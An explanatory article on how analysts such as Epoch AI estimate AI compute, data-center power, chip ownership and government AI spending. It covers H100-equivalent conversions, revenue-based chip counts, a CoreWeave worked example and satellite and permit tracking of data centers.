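# Tracking AI compute, investment and military AI spending

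## What AI trackers count, and how to choose the right quantity

Tracking AI inputs means estimating from the outside how much computing hardware, electricity, private capital and public money goes into artificial intelligence. Research groups, market analysts, energy agencies and defense institutes publish such estimates for governments, investors and one another. Their figures often disagree, and a good part of the disagreement comes from counting different things rather than from counting badly. "American AI compute", for instance, can mean chips that American companies own, chips that they use, or chips that sit in the United States. (AI compute is the processing capacity of chips specialized for AI, as opposed to all the computing in a data center.)

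Outsiders look at inputs because intentions are hard to check. A government can write anything into an AI strategy, and a company can do the same in a press release. Chips, buildings and contracts are easier to check because chipmakers report their revenue every quarter, customs offices record shipments, satellites photograph new roofs and cooling units, and procurement offices publish contract awards.

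For Stargate, both the plan and evidence of what has been built are public. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and its partners announced the project at the White House in January 2025. They planned to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in US data centers by 2029, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The research group Epoch AI estimated that by May 2026 the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had computing power equal to about 510,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It put computing power at zero for each of six other US Stargate sites when it last observed them, between February and April 2026. Those sites may well add computing power later, but readers could not have told from the announcement alone which sites were running.

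Counts of inputs, such as chips and spending, don't measure results. Two developers with the same number of chips can produce models of quite different quality, and a military can spend a great deal on software that nobody uses. Counting inputs is still useful because a shortage sets limits. A company without enough chips cannot train a large model or serve many users, however good its researchers are.

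### The main trackers

Seven organizations supply most of the figures that come up in public debate.

- Epoch AI publishes open datasets on AI chip sales, on the owners, users and locations of the chips, and on the largest AI data centers.
- SemiAnalysis, a market research firm, sells an *Accelerator & HBM Model* of quarterly chip shipments, prices and buyers, and a *Datacenter Industry Model* of power capacity at more than 6,000 facilities.
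- Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, publishes the AI Index, a yearly report that gathers figures on computing capacity, data centers and investment, largely from other groups' data.
- The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body in Paris, estimates how much electricity the world's data centers consume and projects future demand.
- The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes yearly military spending by country, with no separate line for AI.
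- Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, have added up the US government's AI contracts.
- Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studies, among other things, what the Chinese military buys, using its published procurement notices.

### Operations, H100-equivalents, watts and dollars

An AI chip spends most of its time multiplying and adding numbers, so the basic measure of its computing power is operations per second. Makers quote it in teraflops, or trillions of operations per second. The figure depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. With 8 bits instead of 16, most recent chips do twice as many operations per second, but at lower precision.

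Raw totals in operations per second run to more than twenty digits, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a given set of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses this formula:

H100e = number of chips × (peak dense 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ the same figure for an H100)

The group picked the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It picked 8-bit numbers because the major developers now commonly use them for both training and inference (running a finished model).

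For example, Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* gives the peak 8-bit speed of Google's TPU7x chip as 4,614 teraflops. Nvidia lists 3,958 teraflops for the H100, but according to a footnote in its datasheet, that figure assumes "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero, and the speed without it is half as large. The formula uses dense operations, which are those without sparsity, so the H100's speed is 1,979 teraflops and one TPU7x equals 4,614 ÷ 1,979 = 2.33 H100e. A data center with 100,000 TPU7x chips therefore has 233,000 H100e, though an analyst who missed the footnote would calculate 117,000.

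Comparing chips at 8 bits rather than 16 rarely changes the result for new chips. At 16 bits, the TPU7x reaches 2,307 teraflops and the H100 about 990, which gives 2.33, the same ratio as at 8 bits. The choice can matter for older chips. Google Cloud lists the TPU v5p at 459 teraflops in both 16-bit and 8-bit floating-point formats, so it counts as 0.46 of an H100 at 16 bits and 0.23 at 8 bits.

A more serious weakness is that H100e measures theoretical peak speed. Real speed also depends on how fast a chip can fetch numbers from memory and exchange them with other chips, especially in inference. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page included an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Capacity in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold. H100e therefore missed a large part of that year's growth in how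 much work AI agents could do.

Electrical power is the other common measure of size, partly because it is easier to observe from outside. It can be measured at three levels, and reports do not always specify which one they use. Chip power is the rated power of the chip itself, up to 700 watts for an H100. IT power is the power available to all the computing equipment in the building, including servers and network switches. Total facility power adds cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a data center draws about twice the combined rating of its chips, so a million H100s with a combined rating of 0.7 gigawatts (GW) would need roughly 1.4 GW.

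Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a data center's total power to its IT power. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's data center hub in November 2026 had a capacity of 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of total power, a PUE of 1.3. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, so these sites would consume roughly 100 to 140 terawatt-hours a year. Energy agencies usually report data center demand in terawatt-hours, which measure energy over time, so a reader has to convert a capacity in gigawatts before comparing it with their totals.

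Power is also a poor guide to compute when chips differ. The largest site in the hub by IT power was Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 megawatts and 818,000 H100e. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), had 946 megawatts but 1,112,000 H100e, or about 50% more compute per megawatt. Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips, while SpaceXAI mostly buys from Nvidia.

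The choice of unit also affects measured growth, because chips improve over time. OpenAI has disclosed that its computing fleet grew from about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, a little over ninefold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts that into growth from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100e, or about 17-fold. Both rates are correct, but a power company needs the growth in gigawatts, while the growth in H100e is closer to the increase in what OpenAI could do with the machines.

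Dollars allow comparison across chips, buildings and budgets, but only if the prices are measured the same way. Epoch AI values Nvidia chips at what the final customer pays, which includes Nvidia's profit, but it has valued Google's chips at what Google pays its suppliers, mainly the chip company Broadcom. A billion dollars therefore represents a different amount of hardware in each figure. Both figures exclude servers, networks and buildings, which add a great deal to the cost.

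### Stock, flow and coverage

A stock is what exists at a given date, and a flow is what buyers add over a period. Epoch AI's ownership dataset includes both cumulative holdings (stock) and quarterly acquisitions (flow). In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimated the world stock at around 20 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that the flow, measured as new capacity sold each quarter, has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from a rate of roughly sixfold in 2023.

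If yearly additions keep multiplying by 2.5, the last twelve months account for 60 percent of everything ever delivered, and the last two years for 84 percent. Because so much of the stock is new, Epoch AI can leave retired chips in its totals without much error. A stock figure also needs a date, because one that is a year old misses more than half of the current total.

Estimates based on chipmakers' revenue count a chip when it reaches the immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. Assembly and shipping take time, and Epoch AI notes that installation can take weeks or months more. A count based on sales will therefore include chips that a count of working data centers does not yet include, even if both counts are perfectly accurate.

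AI trackers also differ in coverage, the share of the true total that a dataset is thought to contain. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025, so the world total could be anywhere from five to ten times the dataset's sum. Shares calculated from such a dataset are more reliable than totals if the missing part resembles the included part, which the paper suggests is broadly the case here.

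Coverage can distort ratios too. In 2026 Bloomberg reported data from Sightline Climate, which expected about 12 GW of US data centers to open that year but found only about 5 GW of that under construction. SemiAnalysis objected that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW. It suspected that Sightline's list consisted mainly of large, publicly announced projects, which tend to be speculative. SemiAnalysis sells a competing dataset, so it is not neutral, but its objection matters because a list drawn from announcements will make the industry look further behind its plans than it is.

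### Owned, used or located

Suppose a British company buys chips totaling 100,000 H100e, installs them in a data center in Norway and rents all of them to an American AI developer. The site would appear in three national tables as follows.

| What the table counts | Britain | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Use | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Location | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |

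Each of these tables is correct, but adding Britain's figure from one to Norway's from another counts the same 100,000 H100e twice, giving a total of 200,000.

Real sites can also have different owners and users. At Sines in Portugal, the British company Nscale owns the chips and Microsoft uses them. Epoch AI expects the site to grow from 32,000 H100e in April 2026 to 470,000 in late 2027. The Emirati company G42 will own Stargate UAE, and OpenAI will use it. A company may even rent from a rival. Anthropic uses SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, although the two compete as frontier developers, companies that train the most capable AI models.

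Company rankings usually count the compute each company owns. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out, without applying strict legal tests of ownership. For example, it will credit Meta with the Hyperion data center, although outside investors will own part of it. Ownership figures are useful for judging who can sell or withhold compute. They favor the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). Epoch AI estimates that these companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips, come next in importance.

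OpenAI hardly appears in tables of compute ownership because it rents nearly all its compute. But it ranks first in Epoch AI's table of compute use at the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 1.74 million H100e. Use is the right measure for predicting which models a developer can train, but it is harder to estimate than ownership, especially for laboratories inside larger companies. Google DeepMind's range runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and products such as search. The range for SpaceXAI is only 551,000 to 700,000. So far the tracker covers only five US developers, so it cannot support a comparison with China.

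The location of AI chips determines which country's grid powers them and which country's police can enter the data center. Based largely on customs records, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States. Location figures do not show who benefits from the compute, because Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries, and those chips count toward China's total only when compute is tallied by user.

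### From announced money to spent money

Government money passes through several stages before it is spent. Suppose a defense ministry announces a five-year, $1 billion program for drone software. For the first year, it asks the legislature for $200 million (the budget request), and the legislature grants $150 million (the appropriation). The ministry then signs a contract that lets it order up to $600 million of work (the contract's potential value, or ceiling) and places a first order of $40 million (the obligation, which is the amount the government is legally bound to pay). By the end of the year, the contractor has delivered and billed $15 million of work, and the ministry has paid that amount (the outlay).

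A journalist could report this program as $1 billion, $600 million, $200 million, $150 million, $40 million or $15 million and cite a genuine document each time. The ceiling causes the most confusion because it looks like a price. It is the maximum the ministry could pay under the contract if it used every option and placed every order, and the ministry may stop after the first.

In the United States, Congress grants discretionary funding in yearly appropriations bills, but it can also provide mandatory funding through other laws, such as a reconciliation bill, so a total based only on the yearly bills leaves that money out. The Department of Defense (called the Department of War in its own 2026 documents) can sign contracts with a given year's research or procurement money after that year has ended. Appropriations and obligations for the same year can therefore differ, even if the department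 eventually commits every dollar.

Private money has looser stages: an announcement, a signed commitment, and then capital expenditure (capex), a company's spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Stargate's $500 billion is an announcement. Epoch AI reports a firmer figure, OpenAI's commitment to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, but most of that is rent paid to cloud companies. Those companies buy the chips with capex and recover the cost through rent, so adding the rent to the capex would count much of the same hardware twice.

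### Which quantity answers which question

| Question | Quantity to use | Common wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI compute exists? | Stock of delivered chips, in H100e, with its date | Number of chips, regardless of type |
| How fast is the world adding compute? | Quarterly or yearly flow, in H100e | Growth in gigawatts or in dollars |
| Who can rent out or withhold compute? | H100e by owner | H100e by user |
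| How large a model could a developer train? | H100e by user | Its parent company's or cloud provider's holdings |
| Which state has physical control over the chips? | H100e by location | H100e by the owner's nationality |
| How big a grid connection does a site need? | Total facility power, in megawatts | IT power, or the combined rating of the chips |
| How much electricity do data centers consume? | Terawatt-hours per year | Capacity in gigawatts |
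| How much is a company investing this year? | Capex for the year | Announced multi-year totals |
| What does a military want to buy next year? | Budget request | Last year's appropriation |
| What has the legislature paid for? | Appropriations, including mandatory funding | Budget request |
| What has a military committed to buy? | Obligations | Contract ceilings |
| What has it paid so far? | Outlays | Obligations |

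## Counting AI chips from company accounts

Most chipmakers do not publish how many AI chips they sell, but listed companies have to report their revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data therefore divides revenue from AI chips by the average price of a chip to get the number sold. The group then estimates who bought them. Nvidia matters most at both stages because its chips make up over 60 percent of the computing capacity that Epoch AI tracks.

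### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports revenue for its "data center" division and splits it into computing and networking. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, the division's revenue was $115.3 billion, of which $102.3 billion came from computing. Epoch AI starts with the computing figure and subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services. It then divides the rest among chip types, because newer chips cost more and perform more computation. Nvidia does not publish this split regularly, but its executives often give parts of it when they discuss quarterly results with investors. For the quarter ending in January 2025, they reported $11 billion of revenue from the new Blackwell generation, whose main chips are the B200 and the later B300.

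Prices are less certain, partly because reported figures cover different things. For the usual version of the B200, Epoch AI assumes an average price between $33,000 and $42,000, so $11 billion of revenue would represent between 262,000 and 333,000 chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in March 2024 that a single B200 would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Most customers buy racks of 72, which SemiAnalysis priced at $3.2 million to $3.5 million ($44,000 to $49,000 per chip) and the bank HSBC at $2.6 million ($36,000 per chip). A rack also contains ordinary processors, cables and switches, and Nvidia counts some of that equipment as networking rather than computing, so dividing computing revenue by the full rack price would undercount the chips.

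Huang later gave totals that can be used to check Epoch AI's estimates. He said that through October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million GPUs (graphics processing units, Nvidia's name for its AI chips) of the older Hopper generation and 6 million of the Blackwell generation, excluding China. The Hopper figure covers the H100 and H200. The Blackwell figure amounts to 3 million chips, because each chip contains two pieces of silicon and Huang's slide counted each piece as a GPU. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8 percent above Nvidia's figure, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15 percent below.

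The Hopper result is weaker support for the method than it looks. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in January the group found a bug that had made its code use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing the bug pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's disclosure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which returned the total to almost its earlier level. That was a reasonable use of the disclosure, but it means the Hopper match is not independent evidence for the method. The 15 percent gap for Blackwell is a better guide to how far off the method can be when the chipmaker discloses nothing.

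### Dividing Nvidia's sales among its customers

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data begins with Nvidia's statements about groups of customers. For several quarters of 2024 and 2025, Nvidia said that "large cloud service providers" accounted for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI takes these to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia said that "hyperscalers" accounted for slightly over half, and its finance chief explained that this meant the top five, which adds Meta. Because Meta accounts for more than a tenth of the revenue, the earlier statements imply a share of about 60 percent for the five companies together, compared with a little over 50 percent in the later one.

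Nvidia's statements limit the companies' combined share of its revenue, and analysts' estimates divide that share among them. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025 to Microsoft, 9.3 percent to Meta, 7.5 percent to Amazon and 5.6 percent to Google. The research firm Omdia instead estimated how many chips each company bought in 2024: 485,000 for Microsoft, 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon, 169,000 for Google and 125,000 for Oracle. Epoch AI scales Omdia's numbers to revenue shares, averages them with Bloomberg's and rounds the results. It then divides by 0.88 to get shares of data center revenue, because data centers brought in about 88 percent of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024 and hyperscalers have little use for its gaming chips.

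| Company | Share of Nvidia's total revenue, from analysts (2024) | Share of data center revenue, 2024 | Share of data center revenue, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.5% | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 7% | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 7% | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | 4.7% (Omdia only) | about 5% | 7–8% |

The 2025 column differs from the 2024 column because Epoch AI adjusted the shares to fit newer evidence, some of it from capital expenditure (capex). Epoch AI multiplied Nvidia's revenue by Meta's share to estimate Meta's spending on Nvidia equipment, then compared that with Meta's total capex. If Meta's share had stayed at 11 percent, Nvidia's part of Meta's capex would have fallen in 2025, even though Meta was spending heavily on AI. With a share of 13 percent, it rises slightly. This check shows the direction of the error better than its size, and Epoch AI acknowledges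 that the true rise could be steeper. The check also works for Microsoft, but it works poorly for Google and Amazon, which buy many of their own custom chips. Amazon's capex also includes warehouses.

Analysts publish little about Oracle, so Epoch AI checked its estimate against a known site. If Oracle's share was 7 to 8 percent, it bought just over 500,000 H100e from Nvidia in the first three quarters of 2025. By September, the Stargate site in Abilene, where Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, had about 250,000 H100e, or roughly half that total. That is plausible for Oracle's largest project, but the comparison is too imprecise to tell a 7 percent share from a 9 percent one.

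### Correcting for bulk discounts

A company's share of revenue equals its share of chips only if everyone pays the same price. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis figures that put hyperscalers' server prices 5 to 10 percent below those of neoclouds, so hyperscalers get more chips for each dollar. Suppose that P is the full price, d is the discount and h is the hyperscalers' share of the chips. The average price is then

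average price = h × P × (1 − d) + (1 − h) × P = P × (1 − h×d)

Dividing a hyperscaler's spending by this average gives too few chips, because the hyperscaler actually pays P × (1 − d). The correction is the ratio of the two prices:

correction = P × (1 − h×d) ÷ [P × (1 − d)] = (1 − h×d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h = 0.5, the correction is 0.975 ÷ 0.95 = 1.026 for a 5 percent discount and 0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 1.056 for a 10 percent discount. A hyperscaler that accounts for 20 percent of the revenue therefore gets between 20.5 and 21.1 percent of the chips.

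The share h is a share of chips, but Nvidia reports shares of revenue. If r is the revenue share, the exact correction is 1 ÷ (1 − d × (1 − r)), which gives 1.026 and 1.053 for the same two discounts. The difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in the shares.

### Monte Carlo sampling

Prices, customer shares and discounts are all estimated as ranges, so Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo sampling to combine their uncertainty. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats the process thousands of times. The median estimate is the middle result, and the 90 percent interval is the range left after dropping the lowest and highest 5 percent of results. For the B300 in the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI got a median of 541,000 chips and an interval of 461,000 to 638,000. Epoch AI says the top of a typical interval in its sales data is about twice the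 bottom.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* points out that overlapping intervals can make a ranking look less certain than it is. Suppose Nvidia sold between 8 and 12 million chips, of which company A certainly bought 20 percent and company B 15 percent. A then has between 1.6 and 2.4 million chips and B between 1.2 and 1.8 million. The ranges overlap, but A has a third more chips than B whatever the total.

### A worked example: CoreWeave

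CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, publishes unusually detailed figures about its computing capacity. In a March 2025 filing, it disclosed its GPU count and power capacity for three year-ends. During 2025, it reported only power capacity.

| Year-end | GPUs | Power capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 MW |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 MW |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 MW |
| 2025 | not disclosed | 850 MW |

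Epoch AI first works out how much power each chip needs. In 2024 CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW, or 1,472 watts per added GPU. Almost all of these GPUs were Hoppers, each rated at 700 watts, and servers and network equipment account for the remaining power. A separate calculation from the power rating of an H100 server gives 1,454 watts. The close match also supports Epoch AI's assumption that CoreWeave reports IT power, since a figure that included cooling would be higher.

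The 490 MW that CoreWeave added in 2025 could power 333,000 chips if all were Hoppers, or 217,000 if all were B300s, which need an estimated 2,258 watts each. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and installed them after a delay that shrank from three months early in the year to about five weeks at the end. This gives about 247,000 new GPUs. Most were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100e, so the new GPUs add roughly 532,000 H100e. With the 249,000 chips that Epoch AI counts from 2023 and 2024, CoreWeave had about 497,000 GPUs at the end of 2025, or 781,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 758,000 to 805,000.

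Epoch AI checked this fleet against CoreWeave's revenue, assuming that Hoppers rent for $2 an hour and Blackwells for $3, and that customers pay for 80 percent of the available hours. The fleet would then have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported. But $3.5 billion of that estimate comes from 249,000 older chips (249,000 × $2 × 8,760 hours × 0.8), a number CoreWeave had already disclosed. More than half of the new capacity came online in the last quarter, too late to earn much that year. The check therefore mostly tests the assumed rents and is weak evidence for the number of newer chips.

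The power check is more troubling because its result falls below the 90 percent interval of Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene site has 864 H100e per megawatt and multiplies this by CoreWeave's 850 MW to get 734,000 H100e, which it considers consistent with its estimate. But Abilene runs on Blackwells, which do more operations per watt than CoreWeave's older Hoppers, so its ratio should apply only to the 490 MW added in 2025. That gives 423,000 H100e, and adding the 249,000 older chips brings the total to 672,000, which widens the gap to 14 percent below Epoch AI's median. The Abilene figures are also estimates and may be wrong, but the two sets of figures agree less closely than the published check suggests.

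CoreWeave also had chips in storage at the end of 2025, waiting for buildings that would open in early 2026. Epoch AI writes that there were 79,000 of these GPUs, but its total of 520,000 including storage leaves room for only 23,000. The 79,000 is probably the mistake, because Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave had already bought chips for 40 percent of the 145 to 200 MW it would add in the next quarter. At around 2,200 watts each, that is 26,000 to 36,000 GPUs. Using 79,000 in another estimate would overstate CoreWeave's stored chips by a factor of two or three.

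### Why a narrow interval can be wrong

CoreWeave's interval extends only 3 percent to either side of the median because Epoch AI varied just Nvidia's sales of each chip, the delay before installation, and the power needs of the B200 and B300. All 10,000 runs assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as everyone else. If 50 MW of the capacity CoreWeave added in 2025, a tenth of that year's additions, held Hoppers instead of the Blackwells in the model, the estimate would drop by 22,000 to 27,000 H100e, enough to take it from the median to the bottom of the interval.

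Sampling can only capture uncertainties that the analyst has included in the model. Growth estimates have the same weakness. In early 2026, Epoch AI fitted one constant growth rate to all quarterly sales since 2022 and got 3.3-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. By October it had found that growth had slowed to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Because the earlier model used a single rate, its interval could not reflect this change. A forecaster who used the low end as a cautious assumption for 2026 would still have overestimated growth.

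A reader can get a range that better reflects the uncertainty by changing one assumption at a time and recalculating, as with the 50 MW of Hoppers. If a plausible change moves the result outside the published interval, the interval is too narrow to base a decision on.

### Google's and Amazon's own chips

Google does not sell its TPUs the way Nvidia sells GPUs, so its accounts show no chip revenue from which to estimate the number of chips. Epoch AI instead uses figures from Broadcom, Google's main supplier. Broadcom's AI chip revenue in its fiscal year 2024 was $12.2 billion, and its executives said that custom chips made up 65 to 70 percent of this, or roughly $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Broadcom's chief executive sits on the board of Meta, the other main customer, so Meta had disclosed that it spent $987 million with Broadcom. Subtracting that leaves roughly $7 billion to $7.5 billion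 for Google.

For the price, Epoch AI adds up what a TPU costs to make (silicon, memory, packaging and board) and then allows for Broadcom's gross profit margin, the part of the price left after those costs:

price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − margin)

Epoch AI considers margins of 50 to 65 percent plausible. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,000 at the lower margin and $2,857 at the higher one, an increase of more than 40 percent. Epoch AI's median price estimate for the TPU7x, the newest chip of 2025, is $12,000. Other published estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000.

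The mix of chip generations matters even more. Epoch AI's figures imply that the TPU v6e, which Google introduced in 2024, delivers about three times as much computing power per dollar as the older v5e. In January 2026, on the advice of experts, Epoch AI revised its model to assume that Google had switched to new generations faster. According to the Epoch AI changelog, the revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5 percent and their cost by 3 percent, but their computing power by 36 percent.

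Epoch AI at first had no sales figure for Amazon's Trainium2, so it estimated the number of chips from the sites that held them. Using satellite images and company statements, it estimated that two large sites Amazon built for Anthropic held about 1 million of the chips at the end of 2025. It then guessed what share of all Trainium2 chips those sites held, and published a total of 2.5 million. In a note in its data table, Epoch AI said it was "relatively confident" that the number was above 2 million. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million, and the following month Epoch AI cut its estimate to match. The count at the two sites is compatible with Amazon's total, and the error came from the guess about how many chips were elsewhere.

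Epoch AI counts Google as the owner of every TPU through 2025 and Amazon as the owner of every Trainium chip. That rule is harder to apply once the chips are for sale. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that Anthropic was the unnamed customer behind a $10 billion TPU order, and by early 2026 Anthropic's orders had reached $21 billion. Broadcom planned to deliver 1 GW of TPUs to Anthropic during 2026, which Epoch AI converts to about 600,000 chips. If Anthropic buys chips it would otherwise have rented from Google, Google's total falls and Anthropic's rises, even though Anthropic uses the same amount of compute.

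CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone are helping to finance compute for Anthropic and OpenAI, with an initial $35 billion for Anthropic's gigawatt of compute. Because of this outside financing, Epoch AI's ownership figures are a poor guide to whose balance sheet such chips are on.

New customers also make the TPU calculation harder. In 2024 an analyst had to subtract the spending of one other large customer, which had disclosed it. MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* lists chips for OpenAI, Meta and two other companies, with deliveries starting between late 2026 and 2027. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*, but the company does not disclose how much of its revenue comes from each customer.

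### Old figures, leftovers and paywalls

The analysts' figures for each customer's share of Nvidia's sales date from 2024 and early 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. Most of the Nvidia compute in the ownership data is therefore based on shares that Epoch AI carried forward and adjusted. The shares for Google and Amazon are the most likely to be wrong, because both companies were expanding their own chip programs and might have cut back on Nvidia chips. Epoch AI doubts that either company's share fell to 5 percent or less. It cites January 2025 press reports that each had ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks, about 5 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue that year. However, customers delayed or canceled some of those orders.

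About a quarter of all Nvidia compute belongs to owners that Epoch AI groups as "Other" without naming them. They include dozens of neoclouds, companies with their own clusters, and research laboratories. Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100e in September 2025. The group also includes what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments outside the United States support but companies mostly own. These projects brought in 15 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, but they overlap with the neoclouds, so adding the two categories would count some chips twice. Epoch AI takes most of its estimate of chips smuggled into China out of the "Other" group.

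"Other" is what remains after subtracting the named owners, so errors in their estimates carry over to it. If the five hyperscalers own 55 percent of Nvidia's compute rather than the estimated 60, the estimate for them is about a tenth too high, but "Other" grows from 25 percent to 30, an increase of a fifth. Estimates of the smaller companies' compute are therefore much less reliable than estimates for the large ones.

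Better data exists, but much of it costs money. Epoch AI relies on what research firms share publicly, and warns that its work does not replace their paid data. For example, it estimated how Trainium production changed from quarter to quarter by measuring the bars in a chart that SemiAnalysis published. Paying clients also get information sooner. SemiAnalysis says it told its clients in August 2025 that Google would start selling TPUs to other companies. Google and Anthropic confirmed a sale to Anthropic in October.

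### How many AI chips the world has bought

Epoch AI's world total of about 20 million H100e covers chips sold by the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* covered the first release in January 2026, when the total was just over 15 million. Most of the increase comes from sales that the January data didn't include, because its Nvidia figures ended in October 2025. The two big corrections of early 2026 nearly canceled out, because a higher estimate for Google's TPUs added about 0.8 million H100e and a lower estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 removed about 0.7 million.

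The true number is more likely above 20 million than below. Replacing Epoch AI's counts of Hoppers and Blackwells with Huang's would add about 0.9 million H100e. Epoch AI also leaves out smaller product lines, such as Microsoft's Maia, Meta's MTIA and Intel's Gaudi, which it believes make up less than 10 percent of the world's AI compute. If they made up the full 10 percent, the total would be about 22 million.

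Fewer chips were running, because installation takes time. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI records a hyperscaler's chips when Nvidia books the revenue, but mostly records SpaceXAI's when a data center starts up, which makes SpaceXAI look somewhat smaller relative to the hyperscalers than it is.

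None of these figures includes chips that Nvidia has made but not yet sold. Its inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, about 30 percent of a quarter's sales. Dividing that sum by the price of a chip would not give the number of unsold chips, because companies record inventory at what it cost them and some of Nvidia's consists of parts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* separately compares the sales data with the supply of silicon wafers and memory. That comparison adjusts for changes in the inventories of Nvidia and its competitor AMD, because unsold chips have already used up components.

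Epoch AI, which last updated its sales data on November 24, 2026, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Google's entire stock of TPUs at the end of 2025 at just under 4 million H100e (interval 3.1 to 4.5 million). Buyers worldwide acquired more than 10 million H100e in 2025. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as high, they will exceed 25 million, and the world total will pass 45 million by the end of the year. Published ownership shares, such as the hyperscalers' 71 percent, describe the end of 2025. Multiplying them by a 2026 total assumes that the chips sold in 2026, more than half of the stock, went to the same buyers in the same proportions.

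## Measuring data centers from satellite images and permits

Chip sales show how much AI compute exists, but not where it is or whether it is running, so analysts also measure data centers one at a time. Chips turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat, and the cooling equipment that removes it usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI counts this equipment to estimate how much power the computers inside can draw, then uses that figure to estimate the number of chips.

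### Finding a site and following its construction

Analysts learn of most sites from news reports, company announcements, commercial databases or social media. Epoch AI already had the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, on an older list of chip clusters, and it learned of Amazon's sites in Mississippi from the New York Times. Such reports often name only a county. To find the Amazon sites, Epoch AI's analysts searched satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings' design from an Amazon site in Indiana. Without a rough location, the search is much harder because many of the buildings look too generic to pick out, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists.

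Permit applications can appear before a data center is announced. Five months before OpenAI and its partners presented Stargate, the developer Crusoe applied to build a 360 MW gas power plant at Abilene and received approval six days later, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* by Cleanview, which sells data on such projects. Builders need air-quality permits for gas turbines and for the diesel generators that data centers keep for power cuts. The application gives the number and size of the generators, and often includes the owner's name, blueprints and the number of buildings. Builders often size backup generators to carry the whole site at peak load, so adding up their capacity gives an early estimate of the site's power. However, the largest AI sites increasingly install far less backup, so this method underestimates their power.

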